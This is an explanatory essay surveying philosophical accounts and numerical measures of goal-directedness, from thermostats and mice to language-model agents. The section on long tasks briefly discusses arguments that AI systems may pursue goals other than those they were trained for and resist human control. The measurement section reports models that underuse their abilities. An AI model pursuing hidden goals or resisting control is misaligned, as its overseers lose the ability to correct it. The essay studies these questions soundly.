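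Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as heading for a final condition. They admit this is vague, so they add a mechanism in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour along the way, as when a torpedo homes in on a ship. A clock doesn't qualify because its hands aren't heading for a final position, even though people build clocks for a purpose.

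Rosenblueth and colleagues look for purpose only in active behaviour, where the object itself supplies the energy. This excludes the ball, which gets all its energy from whoever lifted it to the rim. A thermostat with its heater qualifies, as do a chess program that responds to its opponent's moves and a company that cuts its prices when sales fall.

Feedback also explains how something can have a goal and keep missing it. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overshoots, turns back too hard, overshoots further the other way, and finally misses the light. Patients with damage to the cerebellum do much the same when they try to drink from a glass of water. Their hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

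One explanation for why moths circle lamps is that they turn their backs to the brightest light, which keeps them upright under an open sky. If so, the feedback corrects the moth's tilt, and the lamp is not its goal, even though the moth appears to seek it.

A snake's strike is a difficult case for this account because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback at some time. A language model that writes a bug fix in one go, without running the software, resembles the snake. If it can run the software, read the error message and try again, it has feedback.

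### Prediction

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) starts instead from the observer and distinguishes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics, as a cook roughly does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the *design stance*, we assume the thing will work as designed, which is how we know, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

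Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance has beliefs and desires in the full sense. The first desires he would attribute to people include survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. Naming one of these, he says, usually ends a series of "Why?" questions, as it did for Hume's man. His best case among machines is the chess program. Few of its opponents know how it works, but they can predict that it won't take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so.

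But Dennett also applies the strategy to clams, thermostats, apple trees and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground. If being describable in this way is enough for having a desire, then the ball wants to be at the bottom of the bowl, and almost everything has goals.

Ascribing a goal to a system has to help us predict something that we couldn't have predicted as well, or as easily, without it. *Dennett's Ark*, Philip Johnson-Laird's review of Dennett in the London Review of Books, gives this as the reason for adopting the intentional stance, that it works and the other stances wouldn't work so well. A ball rolling downhill fails this test, because "it wants to reach the bottom" adds nothing to "it rolls downhill".

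Dennett accepts that the physical stance always works in principle, so a being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need any other. "Better" therefore cannot just mean "more accurate" here. A later passage of his essay, quoted on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*, contrasts such a being, a Martian, with an Earthling who predicts people from their beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would amaze anyone without the intentional stance. Dennett thinks the Earthling has found a real pattern that holds despite all sorts of physical accidents. For example, if we know that a woman wants to catch the 8:05 train, we can predict she will be on the platform by 8:04, whether she walks, cycles or gets a flat tyre and takes a taxi.

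Jonathan Bennett offers a sharper test in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat only opens and closes a switch, and one mechanical explanation covers every case, so by Bennett's test it has no goal. This seems a better place to draw the line than Dennett's, because we lose nothing by describing a thermostat as a switch.

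### Internal representation

Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske hold that a system has a goal only if some internal state represents the goal and plays the right part in producing behaviour. This view is attractive because two systems can behave alike for years and still differ internally in ways that may determine what they do next.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state should carry information about the thing it represents, and it should affect what the system does. The system should be able to reason with the state. The state's structure should mirror that of the thing, and the state should have arisen through some kind of selection, such as evolution or training. A thermostat meets the first two conditions, since its sensor carries information about the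 temperature and works the switch, but it can't reason.

The main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the position on the board from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about a square only 1.7% of the time.

But a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could reconstruct the board even if the model's activity recorded only the list of moves. To rule this out, researchers edit the activity so that a black square reads as white, then check whether the model's next move changes to match. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude from such experiments that language models do represent the world.

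Finding a goal inside a system is harder than finding a representation of the board. A state that represents a win for Black counts as a goal only if it leads the system to act in ways that bring the win about, so we have to look at behaviour too. A program that only commentates on games would also need such a state, without wanting Black to win. Goldstein and Levinstein agree that representations are not enough for desires, and they leave open whether language models have the dispositions to act that desires require.

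A system can probably also have a goal without representing it. A homing torpedo needs only the direction of the ship, not a picture of the ship sinking. Dennett suspects that we imagine all desires as sentences stored in the head because we generalize from desires with exact wording, such as that of someone ordering a two-egg mushroom omelette.

### Acting differently if actions had different consequences

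*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. It uses the example of a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly, but would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Because behaviour can suit a result by accident in this way, the paper argues, we have to ask what the system would do if the world worked differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, for example, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

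"Discovering Agents" illustrates this with a mouse that can go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it sets off to the left, with probability 0.3. Suppose we now put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and let the mouse learn this over many trials. If it switches to going left, its choice depends on where the choice leads. We could instead keep the cheese on the right 90% of the time and make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times out of four. A mouse that wanted the cheese would then learn to set off to the left.

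A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn the heater on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is fixed after training but would have been different if the training environment had been different.

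*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a formal account that ignores how a machine came about. The test is whether we can consistently interpret the machine's internal states as beliefs about a Markov decision process whose state it can't observe directly. Even a machine with no outputs can have such an interpretation. Ignoring the history seems right if we want to predict what a machine will do next, because its designers may not be around to fix it. But Kenton and colleagues are right that simple systems owe much of their apparent purpose to whoever or whatever made them.

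A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the model is in use, but it can still change its behavior within a conversation. If the user mentions that the command for saving a file now deletes it, a competent model will stop using that command to save files. Goldstein and Levinstein appeal to this kind of learning to answer the objection that a system with fixed weights can't have beliefs, and it also answers the same objection about goals.

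The number of agents we find in a system can depend on how finely we describe it. Kenton and colleagues discuss an AI system in which an "actor" picks actions using reward predictions from a "critic". A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one. Similarly, a company can be described as a single agent or as a group of employees with different goals.

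### Reaching a target despite disturbances

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, calls a whole physical system an *optimizing system* if it moves towards a small set of target configurations from a much wider range of starting points, and still does so if something disturbs it on the way. One of his examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with materials and a blueprint. If someone takes down a wall overnight, the builders will put it up again, and the chamber will still end up with a house in it. Billiard balls rolling on a table also come to rest, but they are not an optimizing system, because nudging one changes where they stop.

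A moth and a lamp together can count as an optimizing system because the moth often flies back after someone brushes it away, whereas a satellite pushed out of its orbit has no tendency to return.

The ball also counts, but barely. It will reach the bottom of the bowl from anywhere inside, but a small barrier can stop it. Flint imagines adding a robot that has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom and can lift it over the barrier. He thinks the two systems differ only in degree.

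He doesn't conclude that the ball has a goal. Trees are optimizing systems too, since they keep growing if you cut off a branch, but he treats agents with goals as a smaller class. One difference may be that agents are easier to redirect. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, whereas no tiny change to the ball would make it roll uphill.

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Flint thinks this question often has no answer, just as we can't say whether a planet or its star is "doing" the orbiting.

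### Where the verdicts differ

| | Feedback | Prediction | Representation | Causal adaptation | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No, physics is as easy | No | No | Yes, weakly |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes for Dennett, no for Bennett | Only on loose conditions | Only with its designers | Yes |
| Moth at a lamp | Yes, but perhaps not towards the lamp | Poor | Unclear | Only if we include evolution | Yes |
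| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it scores positions | Yes, if it looks ahead using the rules | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | In its staff and records | Yes | Yes |
| Language model with a task | If it sees the results | Yes, within the task | Of the world, yes; of a goal, unclear | If it learns of the change | If it can try again |

The accounts largely agree about the company, and they agree about a chess program that searches through possible moves. A program that had only memorised good moves would be different, because it would keep playing them after the rules changed.

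Much of the disagreement about the thermostat comes from how many circumstances we consider. In a house with a working heater, "it wants the room to be at 20 degrees" predicts everything the thermostat does. Once someone rewires the heater, the same description predicts the opposite of what happens. Dennett could treat that as a failed prediction, and Flint as a disturbance that the system can't absorb. If we test for goals over a wide enough range of changes, the accounts agree more. All of the accounts allow for intermediate cases, and researchers have used some of the accounts to build numerical measures of goal-directedness.

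Researchers could use these tests to find out whether the coin's old location was the goal of the agent that kept going there. They could put a wall in its way or start it on the far side. An agent that still reached the location would have a goal in most of the senses above, while one that kept running in the old direction would only have a habit.

### Long tasks and wanting

Whether a language model counts as having a goal mostly depends on whether it can see the results of its actions and try again, which long tasks usually require. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing. By "wanting" he meant only the observable behaviour of a system that keeps turning back towards some target, whatever gets in the way. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out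 oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

Soares argues that long projects in a complicated world don't go to plan. Nobody can write down in advance what to do after every possible experimental result, so a system carrying out one of these projects has to keep working out its next step. If it changed targets at each new obstacle, it would never finish. He adds that the target it keeps need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue.

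Other researchers replied that this definition of wanting is too easy to meet. If you ask a language model how to achieve X, it will suggest ways around the obstacles, and if you then ask about Y, it will do the same. It may "want" X in Soares's sense, but you can change what it wants by typing something else. Arguments that AI systems will resist human control depend on wants that people can't change so easily. One defender of Soares answered that a want people can see and control is still a want, and that how far people will be able to control the wants of later systems is a separate question.

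Critics also pointed out that a system can achieve a distant goal even if the AI model inside it doesn't have that goal. Suppose people train a model for a six-month project by rating each hour of its work on how promising it looks. The model's only goal may be to do what its raters approve of, and the project could still get finished. Companies often work like this, with some employees thinking only about this week's tasks and managers worrying about next year.

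Soares called the connection almost a tautology, and that seems right. Finishing a long task despite obstacles means reaching a target despite disturbances, so any system that can do it reliably meets Flint's criterion. But the system that meets it includes the prompt and any people who rate the work, so meeting it doesn't show whether the model has a goal that would survive a new prompt.

AI systems have since become much better at long tasks. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss coding agents, which are language models that break a large job into parts, write and test code, and revise their plans when something fails. They find it natural to describe these agents in terms of beliefs and desires, but they see several complications. The user supplies the goal, and the agent starts each session with no memory of earlier ones. Training, the developer's standing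 instructions and the user's request all influence what the agent does, with no clear order of priority.

Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also make a model behave very differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that it has desires. They suggest two possible answers. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain both behaviors. They don't think the evidence settles the matter.

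### What success at many goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that agents that succeed at many different goals must contain an internal model of the world. This limits the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a model because an agent can look at the world and react.

Their agent acts in a Markov decision process without rewards. The process has finitely many states, the agent can see its current state and get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals ("reach A, then B") or a choice between sequences. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in a row, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

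Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out how its environment behaves. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 for an agent that can handle 101 subgoals in a row, and within about 0.024 for one that can handle 1,001.

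The proof gives the agent choices between two goals that it can't achieve together. Suppose we want to know how often the can-collecting robot runs its battery flat when it searches on low charge. We tell the robot that if it starts by waiting, it succeeds if at most 40 of its next 100 low-battery searches run the battery flat. If it starts by recharging, it succeeds if more than 40 do. A robot that is good at achieving goals will usually pick the option more likely to succeed, so its first move is a clue to the true rate. We can then vary the number 40 and see where its choice switches.

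This resembles inferring what someone believes from their bets on whether a boat is seaworthy, except that here we learn how the world actually works. We can do so because we have assumed that the agent succeeds in it.

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal at all such goals but whose policy reveals nothing about the probabilities. They also tested their method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

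So Brooks's position is hard to maintain for agents that are good at achieving many multi-step goals, at least when they can see everything relevant. But the theorem shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

A world model is not a goal either. In the theorem, the goal comes from outside, and the same policy has to work for thousands of different goals. If the robot has learned that searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, that knowledge is equally useful whether its goal is to collect cans or to run its battery flat. We could therefore know everything the robot has learned about its office without knowing its goal.

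Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. In planning, we use a goal and a model of the world to find a policy. To infer an unknown goal, we need a policy and a model of the world. Richens and colleagues start from the policy and the goal, and recover a model of the world.

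## Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

By Dennett's test, a system has a goal if assuming one helps us predict what it does. Researchers can score predictions, so they have turned this test into a numerical measure. They disagree about what to compare the behaviour with, and some critics doubt that the measure describes the system at all.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that gives its output directly from its inputs, such as "turn right at a wall". An *agent*, in their narrower sense of the word, chooses outputs that serve a goal, such as reaching a balloon. The observer starts by treating the two as equally likely, watches the system, and then applies Bayes' rule:

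P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D).

A is the probability of the behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to what is in front of them and to their own last move, which still allows about 280 trillion different rules. The agents want one of the balloons and usually take one of the best steps towards it. The table scores each explanation by minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the behaviour. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means that the lower-scoring explanation makes the behaviour about 2.7 times as likely.

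| What the triangle does | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only just |

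When the triangle goes straight to a balloon, its path is about 940 times as likely under the agent explanation as under the device explanation, so the probability that it is an agent is 0.999. A triangle doesn't need to be a good agent to count as one. The one that took 66 steps still does, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple reaction would have got it there.

The results depend on which explanations we allow. The triangle that changed balloons halfway counts as an agent only if agents can change goals. If agents must stick to one goal, the misfit rises from 30.3 to 92.1 and the device explanation fits better. Someone might also say that the wall-following triangle wants to stay away from walls, but this explanation was not tested because the only goals on the list were balloons.

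Orseau and colleagues also discuss some less artificial cases. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than the goal of reaching the ground does, because the goal doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat when it is colder than the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing this part as a device would take a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short, so it counts as an agent here. However, like a program that has only memorised good moves, it would presumably fail the test that Kenton and colleagues proposed.

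Ideally the comparison would cover every rule and every goal that a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs. But a device's program can contain a general planner and a goal, so we can also describe any agent as a device. The device description is longer only by the length of the planner, which limits the agent explanation's advantage however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would count heavily against a device that contains a planner.

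All this gives the probability that a system is an agent, not how strongly it pursues its goal. If we watch a mouse for long enough, we can be almost certain that it is not moving at random, whether it goes for the cheese four times out of five or every time.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how goal-directed a system is by, roughly, how much better we can predict it by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a piece of cheese is equally likely to be to the left or the right of a mouse. The mouse can tell where the cheese is, and moves towards it with probability 0.8.

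We begin with a goal the mouse might have, written as a utility function that is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

We then need to know how a mouse with this utility function would behave. A perfect mouse would always get the cheese, but imperfect mice can have goals too. So for every level of success that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, which is why they call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The point of the randomness is to assume nothing about the mouse except how well it does. When there is only one decision, as here, these policies all have the form

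P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The number β stands for how reliably the mouse acts on its preference. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows the mouse becomes increasingly certain to get the cheese.

Next we look for the β that best predicts the real mouse. The best fit is always the one with the same average utility as the observed behaviour, so here it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. That requires e^2β = 4, or β = ln 2. We score its predictions by the average logarithm of the probability they give to whatever the mouse does:

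0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Finally, we subtract the score for pure chance, which is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 because each direction gets a probability of one half. The mouse's goal-directedness is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable, so the predictions score ln 1 = 0 and its goal-directedness is 0.69 nats.

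We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. Over ten trials, the first mouse would typically behave in a way that is about 7 times as likely if it is after the cheese with this β as if it is moving at random. For the second mouse, the behaviour would be 1,024 times as likely.

For a system that makes several decisions, we add up the scores. The total is never below 0, the score of a system that acts at random. Its maximum is the sum of the natural logarithms of the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal policy. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two directions and 13.9 for ten choices among four, so scores from tasks of different sizes are not directly comparable.

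If the mouse can't influence whether it gets the cheese, its goal-directedness score is 0 whatever it does. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy with that utility is to move at random, and assuming the goal adds nothing to our predictions.

Changing the unit or zero point of a utility function shouldn't change the score, but with a fixed β, changing the unit would. With β = 1, the predictions for the mouse that never misses would score −0.13, but if we counted the cheese as +2 and its absence as −2, they would score −0.018. The mouse would seem keener on cheese only because we had doubled the numbers. If we choose the best β each time, doubling the utilities halves β and changes nothing else.

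MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score stays the same if we replace a utility function U with aU + b, for any a except 0, including negative values that reverse the preferences. So a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. This is because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident, and missing the cheese every time is no more likely to be an accident than getting it every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that counts avoidance as negative, by putting a minus sign in front of the score whenever the mouse does worse than chance, but they use the simpler one.

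They also tried the measure on a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent walks from one corner to another beside a cliff and wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. An optimal policy scored 37.8 nats when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when the goal was any of three squares. Many more policies do well at an easier task, so success at it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal.

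Mistakes can lower the score a lot. An otherwise optimal policy that made a wrong move a tenth of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because the policies we compare it with make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas this policy was as likely to step towards the cliff as to take a harmless detour.

### When we don't know the goal

We often suspect that a system has some goal but don't know which. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in a direction nobody has guessed. We can then compute the score for each of many utility functions and take the highest score.

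For the mouse, we might consider every utility function that depends only on whether it gets the cheese. The unit and the zero point don't matter, so there are only three: the mouse prefers getting the cheese, prefers not getting it, or doesn't care. The cliff grid has far more possible utility functions, so MacDermott and colleagues trained a small neural network to find one that fitted the behaviour well. This search may miss the best-fitting function, so the result is only a lower bound on goal-directedness.

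When the goal covered four squares, the optimal policy scored 18.9 for the designers' reward but about 35 for the utility function that the network found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, which testing the designers' reward alone would not have shown.

But if the utility function can depend on the system's own actions, the problem of Shah's twitching robot returns, because any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting utility depend only on the effects of actions, such as which square the agent is in. For the same reason, they think we would learn little by measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

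We can also leave out too many variables. If the mouse is after something we didn't record, its score may be close to 0. A low score therefore means that we found no evidence of a goal among the variables we looked at, which isn't the same as evidence that there is no goal.

A high score can mislead too, because it applies only to the situations in which we measured the behaviour. During the coin agent's training, for example, "get the coin" and "reach the coin's usual place" would have had the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest repeating the measurement after changing the situation, which would bring it closer to the test of Kenton and colleagues, but they leave this to future work. The measurement also requires trying out policies in the system's environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

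### Effort relative to ability

A mouse might miss the cheese a fifth of the time because it isn't very interested in cheese, or because it has a cold and can't smell properly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it by

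GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance within its capabilities − random performance).

Each performance is an average over many attempts. A system scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, however weak they are, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The table applies both measures to imaginary mice, with the cheese again worth +1 and its absence −1.

| Mouse | Chance of getting the cheese | Maximum entropy score | GD |
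|---|---|---|---|
| Smells perfectly and always goes to the cheese | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| Smells perfectly but wanders off a fifth of the time | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Smells the wrong side a fifth of the time and always follows its nose | 0.8 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Moves at random | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Smells perfectly and always avoids the cheese | 0 | 0.69 | −1 |

Only GD distinguishes the mouse that wanders off from the one with a bad nose. The maximum entropy score could also do this, but only if we knew what the mouse smelled. We could then predict the mouse with the bad nose perfectly from the side on which it smells the cheese, and it would score 0.69.

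We usually don't know what a system believes about its situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid and trained probes on its internal activity to recover where it placed itself and the goal. The model's map was coarse, but its moves were broadly consistent with it. Probes like these make it possible to judge an agent's actions against its own beliefs as well as against the facts.

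Everitt and colleagues instead had to find out what language models can do. They chose divisible tasks, tested each model on the parts separately, and calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

In one task, for example, the model has three to five blocks and has to build the tallest possible tower out of two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so it can get a better estimate by measuring several times and taking the average. Everitt and colleagues recorded the model's errors in a separate test, where it only had to estimate the height of one block. They simulated thousands of towers by adding errors of this size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average height of these towers is what the model could have achieved.

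As a made-up example, suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's own towers average 16 cm. Then GD is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

In another task, the model knows the heights and has to say how to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible, which takes thought but no measuring. In a third task, the model also has to build the towers. One in five of its actions is replaced by a random one, and one in five status updates comes with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines the others.

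Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The models fell short mostly because they took too few measurements. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when its only task was to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then started building without doing so. The longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop.

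GD also differed from performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had very high GD on it because they built as well as they did when they only had to build. Two GPT-4 models built almost perfectly when they only had to build, but did no better than the others on the full task, so their GD was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that GD measures something about the model and not just about the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built somewhat better towers when Everitt and colleagues told it to "really go for it", and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. But even with encouragement, it performed well below what it was capable of.

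Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the method now matters more than the individual scores. Its main weakness is that it measures ability by performance on the parts, where a model might not try hard either. A model that put equally little effort into the parts and the whole would get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. That is plausible and fits the drop in measurements, but it means that GD compares effort on a long task with effort on short ones.

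GD also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have given a model another goal in training, such as keeping its answers short, and a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing that goal very effectively. So a low GD doesn't show that a model has no goals or that its goals are weak.

### A classifier for model internals

Xu and Rivera measure a policy's goal-directedness by comparing two ways it might have been produced. We could pick a policy at random, or we could pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is close to optimal for it. They define goal-directedness as the probability of getting the policy in the second way divided by the probability of getting it in the first way.

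Nobody can compute these probabilities directly for a large system, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. We produce equal numbers of policies in both ways and train the classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a policy a probability p of having come from a reward function, the estimated ratio is p / (1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives a goal-directedness of 4.

In artificial environments with ten states, the most useful clue to a policy's origin was whether it stayed in the same state. Policies that came from a reward function did so less often and kept more states reachable.

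Xu and Rivera also tried a version of this on a language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained some copies with feedback on every word fragment of the answers to mathematics problems. Other copies got feedback on only one random fragment, which stood in for rewards that are rare and require looking ahead. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from the models' internal activity. It also worked on copies trained on a different set of mathematics problems, and it placed copies trained with feedback on ten fragments between the two groups.

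This shows that the amount of feedback leaves a recognisable trace. It is much less clear whether the trace has anything to do with goals, since predicting one random fragment of an answer doesn't obviously take more foresight than predicting all of them.

### Whether such measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, scores of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself.

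Some of their objections concern odd cases. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so we can't distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about. Every policy is also equally good if we replace the mouse with a stone, which can't move, or the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse ends up in whichever way it goes.

The maximum entropy score is 0 in all these cases, as long as the utility function depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese or ends up in the black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score anyone could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. They are right, but MacDermott and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and the problem is easy to fix by putting some cheese in the grid and measuring again. Rajcic and Søgaard think that the measure of Everitt and colleagues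 may handle such cases because it accounts for what the agent can do. But the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, since the best possible performance is the same as random performance. This seems the right result, because nothing the mouse does in that grid could show whether it wants cheese.

A harder problem is how finely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or only the protein in it, or not to be hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Each description can be made more specific, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which is right.

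Experiments can settle some of these questions. We can swap the piece of cheese for another, or offer the mouse some other source of protein. But there will always be further descriptions that fit everything the mouse has done so far, and the choice between them affects the score. In the cliff grid, for example, the same policy scored 18.9 for reaching any of four squares and about 35 for reaching the nearest ones. This objection stands, but it matters less if we have a particular goal in mind and want to know how well it predicts the system.

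Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. Each mouse can smell the cheese and see what the other decides, and they decide at the same time. Each decision now depends on the other, but the maximum entropy measure requires a causal model without cycles. The mice may also try to outwit each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Methods from game theory can handle this in principle, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

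We can avoid the circle by dividing time into smaller steps, so that each mouse reacts to what the other did a moment ago. If the second mouse has a fixed policy, we can treat it as part of the first one's environment and compute the score as before. But if the second mouse keeps adapting, the first one's score may change even though its own policy hasn't. So the objection is serious for AI systems that deal with people and with one another, which include most systems anyone would want to measure.

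Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that looks for cheese may internally register only something yellow. To show how hard it is to identify a goal from a system's internals, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

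The experiment is weaker than the argument. Xu and Rivera's classifier used the activity of copies of a single model, not the raw weights of separately trained networks. Running the 1,000 networks on examples of both tasks would probably also have been enough to sort them. So the information was there, but in a form the classifiers couldn't use.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) support the general claim in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something is an agent always depends on prior choices, which they call a reference frame. We have to decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables could count as causes of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For instance, we could count a person's stick as part of the person or as part of their surroundings. We could also say that a broken thermostat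 that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, unless some principle rules this out.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes the more relaxed view that a measure of goal-directedness makes the interpretation explicit and relative to the goals under consideration.

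The relaxed view seems right but incomplete. A car's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the road or to another car, but that doesn't make speed a matter of opinion. Similarly, two people who agree on the variables, the possible goals and the test situations will compute the same score for the same mouse. If they report that a system has a goal-directedness of 0.19, they must also report those choices. The comparison with speed is limited, though, because we can convert a speed from one frame to another but have no general way to convert these scores. Abel and colleagues have also yet to define their frames mathematically.

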